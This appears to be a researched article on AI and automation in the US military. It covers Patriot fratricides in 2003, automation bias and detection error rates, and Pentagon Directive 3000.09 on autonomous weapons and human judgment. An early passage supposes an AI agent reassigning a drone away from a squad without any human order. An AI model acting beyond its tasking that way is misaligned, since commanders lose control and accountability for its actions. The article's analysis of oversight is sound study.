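Rivet hopes to save soldiers' attention by letting them delegate more. Marra told Military Times that he wants soldiers to command AI agents (programs that carry out a task in several steps), which would then control drones and robots. His goal is a system in which "an agent and a robot can task each other". The company has delivered glasses, but the agents are a longer-term ambition.

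In principle this could work well for scouting. A soldier gives one order instead of a dozen, asking for a watch on the road to the north. An agent picks a drone, sends a replacement when its battery runs low, and reports only if something moves. But a drone that detects a truck might request a second drone, which the agent takes from a squad that was relying on it. No person ordered that, and the squad may not learn why it lost its drone for some time. The Army would need to limit what an agent can take and keep a record that traces each drone's movements back to someone's order.

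In Marra's example of an order, a soldier tells a drone that "there is a target over that hill" and asks it to circle, look and send back video. The soldier has called the thing a target before the drone has seen it, though he may only mean something worth looking at. If the language model copies the word into the drone's instructions, the video could come back labeled "target", and an officer who opens it later may assume that the drone identified one. Software for these orders should keep a soldier's suspicions separate from sensor detections.

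According to Defense One (2025), Rivet aims to deliver information about how the battlefield might change directly to a soldier's eye. If a display marks both the enemy's current position and its probable future position, the two marks need to look very different, because a frightened soldier might shoot at either.

### Nine soldiers with nine drones

A US Army rifle squad has a leader and two teams of four. The leader decides where each team goes and which direction each soldier watches. Flying a drone by hand takes soldiers away from moving and watching. At Fort Irwin in July 2026, a scout flew one sitting on an equipment case with goggles over his eyes, while a sergeant sat beside him to wipe off the dust, according to DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave Desert* (2026). A soldier who can send a drone somewhere with one order can stay on his feet and look around.

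However, if all nine soldiers can command drones, the squad leader has more to coordinate. Two soldiers may send drones to the same barn while nobody checks the road. Each soldier still has to look at the video sometimes, and when two do so at once, more than a fifth of the squad isn't watching its surroundings. The radio network also has limited capacity, so somebody has to decide whose video gets through. Nine video streams at 2 megabits per second need 18 megabits per second in total, or 54 if each stream passes through two relays on a shared channel, because the network then transmits everything three times.

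The leader could assign each drone a sector and a purpose, as squads already do with machine guns, and let only certain soldiers move it. Most of the squad would then see the results without being able to redirect the drone. This gives up some of the speed that Anduril advertises, but it keeps one person responsible for how the whole squad observes the terrain. Markoff's approach would put some of this coordination into software, which would store the commander's goals, the limits on each unit and its agreements with neighboring units, and offer options to a soldier who is out of contact. That could help a squad act sensibly when its radio fails, at least until events make the stored goals out of date.

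These helmets probably won't make leaders talk any less. Although the stand-in headset has instant messaging, a platoon leader wearing it at Camp Beauregard still coordinated with his squad leaders by voice radio, as Montanaro shows. A shared picture also lets senior officers see what a squad sees, which may tempt them to direct it themselves. The squad leader would then have to answer to them while watching the treeline.

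### What the enemy can hear

A soldier who shares a position or a drone's video has to transmit, and an enemy can locate a transmitter without understanding a word of the message. Direction finders measure the bearing of the signal from two or more places and see where the lines cross. With an error of two degrees at five kilometers, each line could be about 175 meters off. If the errors are random and the soldier stays put, averaging *n* readings reduces them:

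average error = error of one reading / √*n*

A headset that reports its position every ten seconds gives the enemy 100 readings in under 17 minutes. Those readings are enough to cut the error in its estimated location from 175 meters to about 17, which is close enough for artillery. Thirty headsets transmitting from one wood would also reveal roughly how many soldiers are in it.

Anduril says that its network will keep working when an enemy interferes with it, but the enemy may still be able to detect its signals. Designers can make the signals shorter and weaker so that they are harder to detect. In open terrain, cutting the power to a hundredth cuts the signal's range to a tenth, both for enemies trying to detect it and for teammates trying to receive it. The unit then needs more relays, which also transmit.

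A soldier could instead switch off the transmitter and only receive. The headset would still show the enemy positions and drone reports that others send out, and it would be much harder to find. But the soldier's marker would freeze or vanish from everyone else's display, including that of anyone about to approve a strike nearby.

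## The Patriot shootings of 2003 and the errors of automated threat detection

No maker has published how often its helmet marks a civilian as a threat, but the US Army has used software to label threats in combat for decades. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly jets that its software had classified as enemy missiles, killing three aircrew. Close investigations by Britain and the United States still provide some of the best public evidence of what happens when people have to check a machine's label quickly.

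A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its software tracks the objects the radar detects and uses their flight paths and other signs to classify them. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes the shot (a human "in the loop"). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (a human "on the loop").

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, thinks it was reasonable to let Safeguard's computers run the battle, given the stakes and how high the system operated. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where a mistake is much more likely.

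In Iraq, Patriot's mission was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

Shortly before 3 a.m. on March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

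The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), their display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The battery sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF), but it received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed.

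The British board of inquiry found that almost every check that might have saved the Tornado had failed:

| Check | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet |
| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado's did not reply, probably because its power supply had failed |
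| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1) | All coalition aircraft used it, but the battery did not have the codes loaded |
| Cockpit warning | Some IFF power failures set off no warning, so the Tornado's crew did not know they had a fault to report |
| Other units' information | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery |
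| Return route | The planners could have kept the route away from the Patriots, but did not allow for where the batteries were |

The board concluded that an encrypted reply would have prevented the shooting. It also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But the Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crews had practiced mostly against generic threats, with little training on the missiles Iraq had or on recognizing false alarms.

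The board also lists "autonomous" operation of the battery as a cause, meaning that the crew were working by themselves, without the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The term does not refer to the software's autonomy.

US Central Command put more weight on the Tornado's faulty equipment. It concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two accounts are compatible, because the crew could have followed rules that were themselves inadequate. The British board criticized the rules of engagement as too weak to stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft.

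### Two radars and a missile that did not exist

After the Tornado was shot down, some Patriot units kept their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

On April 2, two US Navy F/A-18s passed near Karbala, in central Iraq, on the way back to their aircraft carrier. A Patriot battery reported one of them to its command center as an Iraqi missile, and the center accepted the report. Seconds later, a second battery detected a missile and judged that it was aimed at the battery. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, according to the Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The Patriots fired and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan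 White.

The summary did not explain how so many people had mistaken a jet for a much faster missile. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, gives the likely reason. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could interfere and produce a "ghost track", the path of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The second battery's report sounded like confirmation, but it probably came from the same fault and so added little independent evidence.

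Accounts of the last step differ. The Washington Post reported that the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Hawley, the tactical director, who was in charge there, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. After his order, the system could fire without human approval, and he had only seconds to notice and intervene.

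Hawley doubts that the crew knew they were shooting at a jet. The missile flew toward the ghost track, switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18 instead. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight. Central Command eventually said the shooting warranted no disciplinary action.

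In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after its radar had locked on to the jet. Nobody was hurt.

### Trusting the system without question

In 2004, the Army asked Hawley's laboratory to explain why Patriot crews had made these mistakes. The general who made the request described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He was worried about a lack of vigilance, and the researchers at first looked for the cause in the crews.

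Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts most of the blame on failures that preceded the shootings. Operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and the information never reached the training or procedures of the crews responsible for catching these errors. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, its units came to value "trusting the system without question".

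Their training made things worse. Crews practiced fixed drills until they could do them quickly, and the Army certified them on that basis, but they got little practice with ambiguous cases. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions. Its own board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

Hawley's harshest conclusion is that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. If the operators always accept the system's label, their presence only affects who gets the blame. He had made much the same argument in an unpublished paper in 1992, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him 12 years later that he had predicted everything that happened.

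*Machine Failing* goes further, arguing that even experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much with so little time and information. It blames a development process in which the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, involved the software's users only at the end, when changes were expensive. The claim about operators seems right for the ghost track, which gave them little reason for suspicion. It is less convincing for the Tornado, because the British board thought a short delay would probably have prevented the shooting, and crews can learn to wait.

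### One alert in eleven

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts if real threats are rare. Suppose a drone's camera surveys 1,000 vehicles and people, of which 5 are hostile. The software finds 95% of the hostile ones and wrongly marks 5% of the harmless ones as hostile.

- True alerts: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75, or about 5
- False alerts: 995 × 0.05 = 49.75, or about 50

So about 55 boxes appear on the display, and only one in eleven marks a real threat. In general, if *p* is the share of objects that are hostile, *d* is the share of hostile objects that the software finds and *f* is the false alarm rate,

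share of alerts that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The answer depends heavily on *p*, which varies with the place, not the software. If half of the 1,000 objects were hostile, as they might be on a test range, 95% of the same detector's alerts would be real. A maker could truthfully advertise that figure even though a soldier in a busy town would see ten false alerts for every real one. Overall accuracy is just as poor a guide, because in the town this detector would label 95% of objects correctly, while a broken one that never marked anything would score 99.5%.

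Even a rare software error could have led Patriot to report several false missiles in Iraq, because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles along with the nine real ones.

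With about 60 Patriot units deployed, the board estimated that units could have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Two fatal mistakes would be a tiny fraction of those, but they were 18% of the 11 engagements in which US Patriot units fired. The second rate mattered more to anyone flying nearby. Neither rate includes the times when Patriot misclassified a jet and nobody fired. *Machine Failing* reports that pilots feared flying near the batteries because the radars locked on to them so often.

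### What a higher threshold misses

Raising the threshold, the score above which the software marks an object, reduces false alerts. It also removes some correct alerts, because a half-hidden enemy may score lower than a suspicious-looking tractor.

The table shows the effect on the example detector, assuming that the scores of hostile and harmless objects follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Real scores are less regular, but the same pattern generally holds.

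| False alarm rate | Threats found | False alerts | Threats missed (of 5) | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 100 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 5% | 95% | 50 | 0.25 | 9% |
| 1% | 83% | 10 | 0.8 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 1 | 2.1 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 33% | 0.1 | 3.3 | 94% |

In the last row, alerts are nearly always correct, but the software misses two out of three threats. No threshold eliminates both false alarms and missed threats. Only a better detector or more information about each object can reduce one error without increasing the other.

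The right threshold depends on what happens after an alert. If a soldier only glances at a treeline, 50 false alerts may be tolerable, at least until the soldier starts ignoring them. If each alert leads to a shot, the second row means destroying about ten harmless objects for every threat. Missed threats can also be deadly. In 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The cause was a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran, so a different threshold would not have helped, but deaths like these are why air defenders fear waiting too long.

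A second check can do more than a stricter threshold. Suppose a second sensor with the same error rates also checks every object, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If the display shows only what both sensors mark, false alerts fall from 50 to about 2.5, and the pair still finds 90% of the threats. Nearly two in three alerts are then real. If both sensors make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing, and only one alert in eleven is real. The two radars near Karbala were closer to this second case.

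A person can also be the second check. An operator who rejects nine out of ten false alerts cuts the 50 to 5, but one who has learned to trust the system and rejects only one in five leaves 40.

### Away from the test range

Both error rates in the example hold only for conditions like those in which they were measured. Patriot used written criteria to classify what it detected, whereas most newer recognition software, in helmets and on drones, learns from labeled pictures. Such software can go wrong in several ways when the scene changes.

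Software trained mainly on images of tanks on sand may rely partly on the sand to recognize them, so it does worse in an orchard. There it also encounters harmless objects it was never trained to reject, such as hay bales or irrigation pumps. Smoke and dust remove detail from ordinary camera images. Thermal cameras can see through some smoke, but they need a difference in temperature, and a truck that has stood all night with its engine off may be about as warm as the ground around it.

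A partial view can hide the features that distinguish one object from another. If two aircraft differ only in the tail, and a cloud covers the tail, neither software nor a person can tell them apart. The software may still choose one, because many recognition programs have to pick from a fixed list of labels.

Decoys are a worse problem, because the enemy builds them with the features the software looks for. A good wooden howitzer with a heater inside may score higher than a real one hidden under a net, so a stricter threshold would reject the real gun first.

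Civilians often drive the same pickup trucks as fighters, so a sharper camera does little to tell them apart. The difference is who is inside and what they are doing, and finding that out may take several minutes of watching or a call to somebody who knows the village. The Tornado posed a similar problem. It was flying the way a missile might fly, so the evidence that it was friendly had to come from something other than its path.

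If such conditions cut the detector's success from 95% to 80% and doubled its false alarms to 10% (illustrative figures), it would give 4 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so about one alert in 26 would be a real threat. The display would look much the same as before. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that AI errors tend to be plausible but false outputs, which people notice less easily than an obvious breakdown.

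The Army upgraded Patriot's software after 2003, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that the same kind of mistakes still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for. A test that follows its script will therefore tend to make the system look safer than it is.

### Nine thousand people and an airplane

The Patriot investigations show that crews trusted their system too much, but they cannot show how common such overtrust is. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

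Participants had to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own country or an enemy. They learned what to look for and did five practice rounds with feedback. They then did ten test rounds, in which part of the airplane was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each picture. After answering, they usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

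People changed their answer 23% of the time after getting advice. The advice must have agreed with their first answer in about half of the rounds, so they probably switched in nearly half of the disagreements. They switched more often when the task was harder, and less often if they had done well during practice.

People with a little knowledge of AI were the most willing to follow its advice. The estimated chance that people would switch their answer on an AI's advice was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. The differences are modest, and the estimate for the most knowledgeable group is based on few people, as only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

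Switching an answer also isn't necessarily a mistake. During practice, the average participant identified 2.65 of 5 airplanes correctly, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, especially from an adviser said to have been extensively tested. The experiment is decent evidence about who relies on AI, but weaker evidence that they rely on it too much.

Kahn and her colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answer 14% of the time and the civilians 23%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no clear difference to the cadets, but they switched nearly twice as often if the adviser had undergone extensive testing. The young civilians hardly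 distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education may be why, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets also got 77% of the practice airplanes right, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they had more reason to stand by their first answer. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets risked only a wrong answer in a 12-minute survey, whereas the Patriot crew thought that a missile was about to hit them.

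The cadets' attention to testing is encouraging, but it protects them only if what they hear about the tests is true. The Patriot crews also believed their system was well proven, and nobody had told them about the tests it failed.

More accurate software can make operators check its output less carefully. Kahn and her colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct labels in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely.

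### Errors that people make by themselves

People would not necessarily do better without the software. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and her colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

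*Machine Failing* complicates the case. Crew members reported that the airliner was descending toward them when it was climbing. They may have misread its shrinking distance as a falling altitude, or looked up the wrong aircraft because the system had automatically reassigned the airliner's track number. The computer had the right information but displayed it badly, so its accuracy didn't help the crew.

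Tiredness makes people worse at both watching and reacting. When the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, investigators found that the sailors on the bridge were acutely fatigued, and also blamed a confusing touch-screen steering system. That was a steering error, but fatigue also impairs sailors and soldiers who have to identify targets after being awake for most of two days. Software doesn't get tired, so the time of day affects its error rate only if the light or the scene changes.

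In December 2024, more than 20 years after the Patriot shootings, a trained crew with modern equipment made a very similar mistake. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18, whose crew ejected, and nearly hit a second one. The Navy released its investigation a year later, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). Investigators called the shooting preventable and found that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the watch team's grasp of events, according to Task & Purpose. They also pointed to a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of its group, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

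People are too slow to counter some threats unaided. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage. The Defense Science Board counts eight of the engagements as certain successes and the ninth as probable. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a high degree of automation is necessary against a large missile attack, because operators who insisted on approving every shot would be overwhelmed. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force forbade its units to fire without specific Air Force permission, even in self-defense. That made another friendly shooting much less likely, but there was often too little time to ask, and Hawley says the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles at the areas Patriot protected.

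The Army later added a less drastic fix, a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before the system engages but doesn't put the launchers on standby. Crews also began to train on incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to query the system about its labels. But Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, says the reform stalled. Units got new training equipment, but the Army mostly kept its old way of teaching and still moved people to other jobs before they became experts.

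Hawley's conditions for using such a system safely would also apply to a helmet or a drone. Users have to accept that it makes mistakes, learn from experience when to expect them, and practice at length on difficult cases. Developers have to test the system with real users early enough to change it. Software and people can then catch many of each other's errors, because a tired soldier and a recognition program tend to fail in different ways, but this advantage disappears if the soldier just repeats what the program has marked.

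### The school in Minab

Investigators have not publicly established what part software played, if any, in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Kahn and her colleagues cite reports that during the war against Iran, US Central Command relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which combines data and helps identify targets. Those reports are a reason to ask whether software handled the information behind the strike, but they aren't evidence that software caused it. An old map, a mistaken analyst, a recognition error or a weapon that missed could all lead to the same result. To distinguish between these causes, investigators would need records of who or what first proposed the target, how old the information was, and what the people who approved the strike saw.

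## US rules on what a weapon may decide

Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but most of it is a procedure for designing, testing and approving them. The Pentagon may build and use a weapon that picks its own targets if the weapon passes realistic tests and, unless an exemption applies, senior officials approve it twice. The directive does not require a human in the loop.

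Human Rights Watch (2023) called the policy's latest revision an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added a flow chart and an advisory working group but no major new limits.

### Human judgment and testing

The directive's general rules apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The weapons must be designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive does not define. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

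A person can exercise this judgment without approving each shot. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which may then operate by itself. Suppose a commander has watched a valley all morning and is confident that the only vehicles in it are enemy tanks. She releases a drone to attack any tank it finds there in the next 20 minutes. She has exercised judgment over the use of force without choosing a particular tank. If the valley also held farmers on tractors, the same order might not be appropriate.

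Tests must resemble real operations, including an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for more input. Its controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system does. That rule addresses the confusion over Patriot's automatic mode near Karbala in 2003.

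The directive requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" but does not specify what those levels are. It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Officials assessing a drone that finds 83% of threats and wrongly marks 1% of harmless objects as threats would have to decide whether that was good enough, and the directive does not require them to publish their decision.

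### Two approvals

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
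| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Controls, training and procedures have demonstrated it |
| Risk of hitting the wrong thing | The design and the plan for using it account for risks to non-targets | Someone is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed reliability and shown that engineers can correct the software quickly |
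| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Both approvals can come fairly late. For most programs, formal development starts only after a preliminary design review, and "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The Army left unclear whether the Long-Range Precision Munition picked its own target at Project Convergence. If it did, the trial may not have needed either approval, depending on how far development had gone. The Army would need the second approval before giving soldiers a munition with that ability.

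A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. This is sensible for recognition software, which can fail in new surroundings. But the directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software on new data. A team that retrains a drone every week against new decoys would have to keep judging whether the accumulated changes require a new review.

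### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming

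The last three exemptions cover only attacks on equipment, not people. A supervised gun that protects a supply robot by shooting down drones could be exempt from the review, but the same gun would need it if it also selected approaching soldiers as targets.

Patriot's automatic mode, which crews need against large missile attacks, would fit the second exemption. The exemption depends on a weapon's intended targets, but a weapon can also hit unintended ones, as Patriot did with two friendly jets in 2003. Exempt weapons still have to meet the general rules on testing and human judgment, so the quality of that testing matters even more.

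The department is speeding up the other checks for counter-drone weapons, many of which would also be exempt. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on September 28, 2026, that calls for legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Moving faster is reasonable when drones are attacking a base, though reviewers will have less time to find mistakes.

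In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the two-stage approval. The requirements for human judgment, realistic testing and a legal review also appear in parts of the directive that the waiver clause does not mention. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

Commanders can't get around the procedure by changing how they use a weapon. If a semi-autonomous drone could also choose targets, a commander would need specific approval before letting it do so.

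### Five machines under the directive

The table applies the 2023 directive to five machines like those that armies are testing.

| Machine | Who or what selects a target | Status | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo helicopter | Nobody | Unarmed platform, so not covered | No |
| Scouting drone | Nobody, since it only reports | Unarmed platform, so not covered | No |
| Strike drone that follows a chosen target | Operator | Semi-autonomous weapon | No, unless it also has an autonomous mode |
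| Strike drone that chooses its own target | Drone | Autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |
| Helmet that recommends a strike | The person who accepts the recommendation | Not an autonomous weapon | No |

The helicopter can crash into the troops it is supplying, and the scout can mistake a farm truck for a rocket launcher. The directive leaves both risks to other rules, such as those on flight safety and targeting. If the scout were also equipped to pick out enemy radars and jam them, it would probably count as an autonomous weapon, though it would be exempt from senior review.

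A long flight can blur the line between following a target and choosing one. Take the earlier example of a strike drone that needs 33 minutes to reach a truck moving at 40 km/h. If nobody sends it an update, it has to search everywhere the truck could have gone:

search area = π × (target's speed × age of the report)²

That comes to about 1,500 square kilometers. With one similar truck for every 10 square kilometers, the drone could find around 150 of them, and it would be hard to argue that the operator had selected the one it hit. If a scout sends a new position one minute before the drone starts searching, the area shrinks to about 1.4 square kilometers, which would hold another similar truck about 14% of the time. The drone and its software are the same in both cases. The directive calls for procedures that make a correct match likely, but it doesn't specify how likely.

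Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 was a real case of this kind. According to Just Security, operators used their screens to choose the final groups of targets at airfields deep inside Russia, but the drones could identify and prioritize targets and attack after losing the radio link. Under the US definitions, the drones were probably semi-autonomous if the operators chose a particular row of parked bombers, and autonomous if the drones could attack any bomber they found.

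A drone that chooses its own targets needs both approvals for an attack, but might not need them for defense. Thunder, Anduril's planned uncrewed wingman, could carry munitions for shooting down drones. It would fit an exemption if it picked out incoming drones by itself under an operator's supervision, but not if it picked out trucks to destroy on the ground.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a weapon is fully autonomous. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking retreating forces without a data link to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but their manufacturer, STM, says a human operator carries out the strikes.

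### The helmet's influence

A helmet that recommends strikes is not an autonomous weapon because a person still selects the target. Suppose the software behind a network of helmets reviews 2,000 objects in a day and recommends 50 strikes, five of them mistakes. No person looks at the other 1,950 objects, which may include the most dangerous one. An officer who checks each recommendation against fresh video might catch four of the mistakes, while an officer who accepts every recommendation would order all five mistaken strikes. In both cases a person has selected every target, so the system's status under the directive is the same.

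*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that automation bias and short decision times turn human supervision into "rubber-stamping". This fits the Patriot crews better than the West Point cadets, who mostly kept their own answers. How much a helmet's user decides therefore depends on training, time and the quality of the picture, but none of these affects whether the system counts as an autonomous weapon.

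The directive might still cover the helmet, because a semi-autonomous weapon may include software that points out targets. If the Army treated the helmet, its network and a strike drone as a single weapon system, the rules on realistic testing and clear controls would apply to all three, but they might apply only to the drone if the Army bought the helmet as a separate display. The Army could therefore test the same recommendation software quite differently depending on how it defined the weapon.

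The classification also depends on what happens if the officer does nothing. If the software launched the strike unless the officer objected within 30 seconds, the combination could select and engage a target with no further human input. That would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which would need both approvals if it was meant for attack rather than defense. The two versions could look almost identical to the officer, with the same picture, label and button.

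### A doctrine about the future

The US military's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor. US forces may even have to adopt "completely autonomous systems" if future wars are fast enough and adversaries' AI is advanced enough, according to passages quoted in a Bloomberg article on NDTV. The passages come from a new chapter on the future of targeting, so they do not authorize any weapon.

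It is also unclear what "initiates actions" would include. Directive 3000.09 does not apply if AI sends a scouting drone to look behind a hill, but a weapon is autonomous if AI begins a strike while a person only watches. The doctrine mentions "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not contain them.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That may well describe current US practice, since Just Security found no reports of the United States deploying an offensive, fully autonomous weapon. But the statement is hard to reconcile with Patriot's automatic mode, unless the "critical" decision is to switch that mode on. The department could also change its practice without changing the directive.

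In early 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, disagreed with the Pentagon over how its models could be used. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. A court blocked the government's measures in March, but an appeals court ruling in April undid that order, the Congressional Research Service reports. No frontier AI model was publicly known to be inside an autonomous weapon at the time. Claude had reportedly helped to plan strikes on Iran, according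 to NOTUS, which is much closer to how the AI helmet is used than controlling a weapon would be.

### The overdue directive

On June 5, Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by December 5, 2026, so the 2023 directive remains the latest public text and the changes are unknown.

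A new version of the directive could exist without being public. The April doctrine became known only when Bloomberg reviewed it about two months later, and its latest public edition dates from 2018. But Congress's defense committees should learn of any change to the directive because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires the defense secretary to notify them within 30 days and explain the reasons.

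The memorandum gives few clues about the contents. It criticizes earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", which could point to fewer reviews. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" here means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a human on the loop could do. The memorandum does not require a human in the loop. The Pentagon must review the directive every year, which could help the rules keep up with the technology, or make them harder to follow for a weapons program lasting several years.

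Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in June who would deal with the risks to civilians from autonomous weapons and from "AI-enabled decision support systems", which would include the helmet. If the new directive covers such systems, that could affect soldiers sooner than any change to the rules for fully autonomous drones.

Congress could also set rules that a defense secretary cannot rewrite. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defense bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military uses AI to plan attacks. It would also bar AI from deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon, according to NOTUS. Other provisions would turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents and share its safety tests with Congress.

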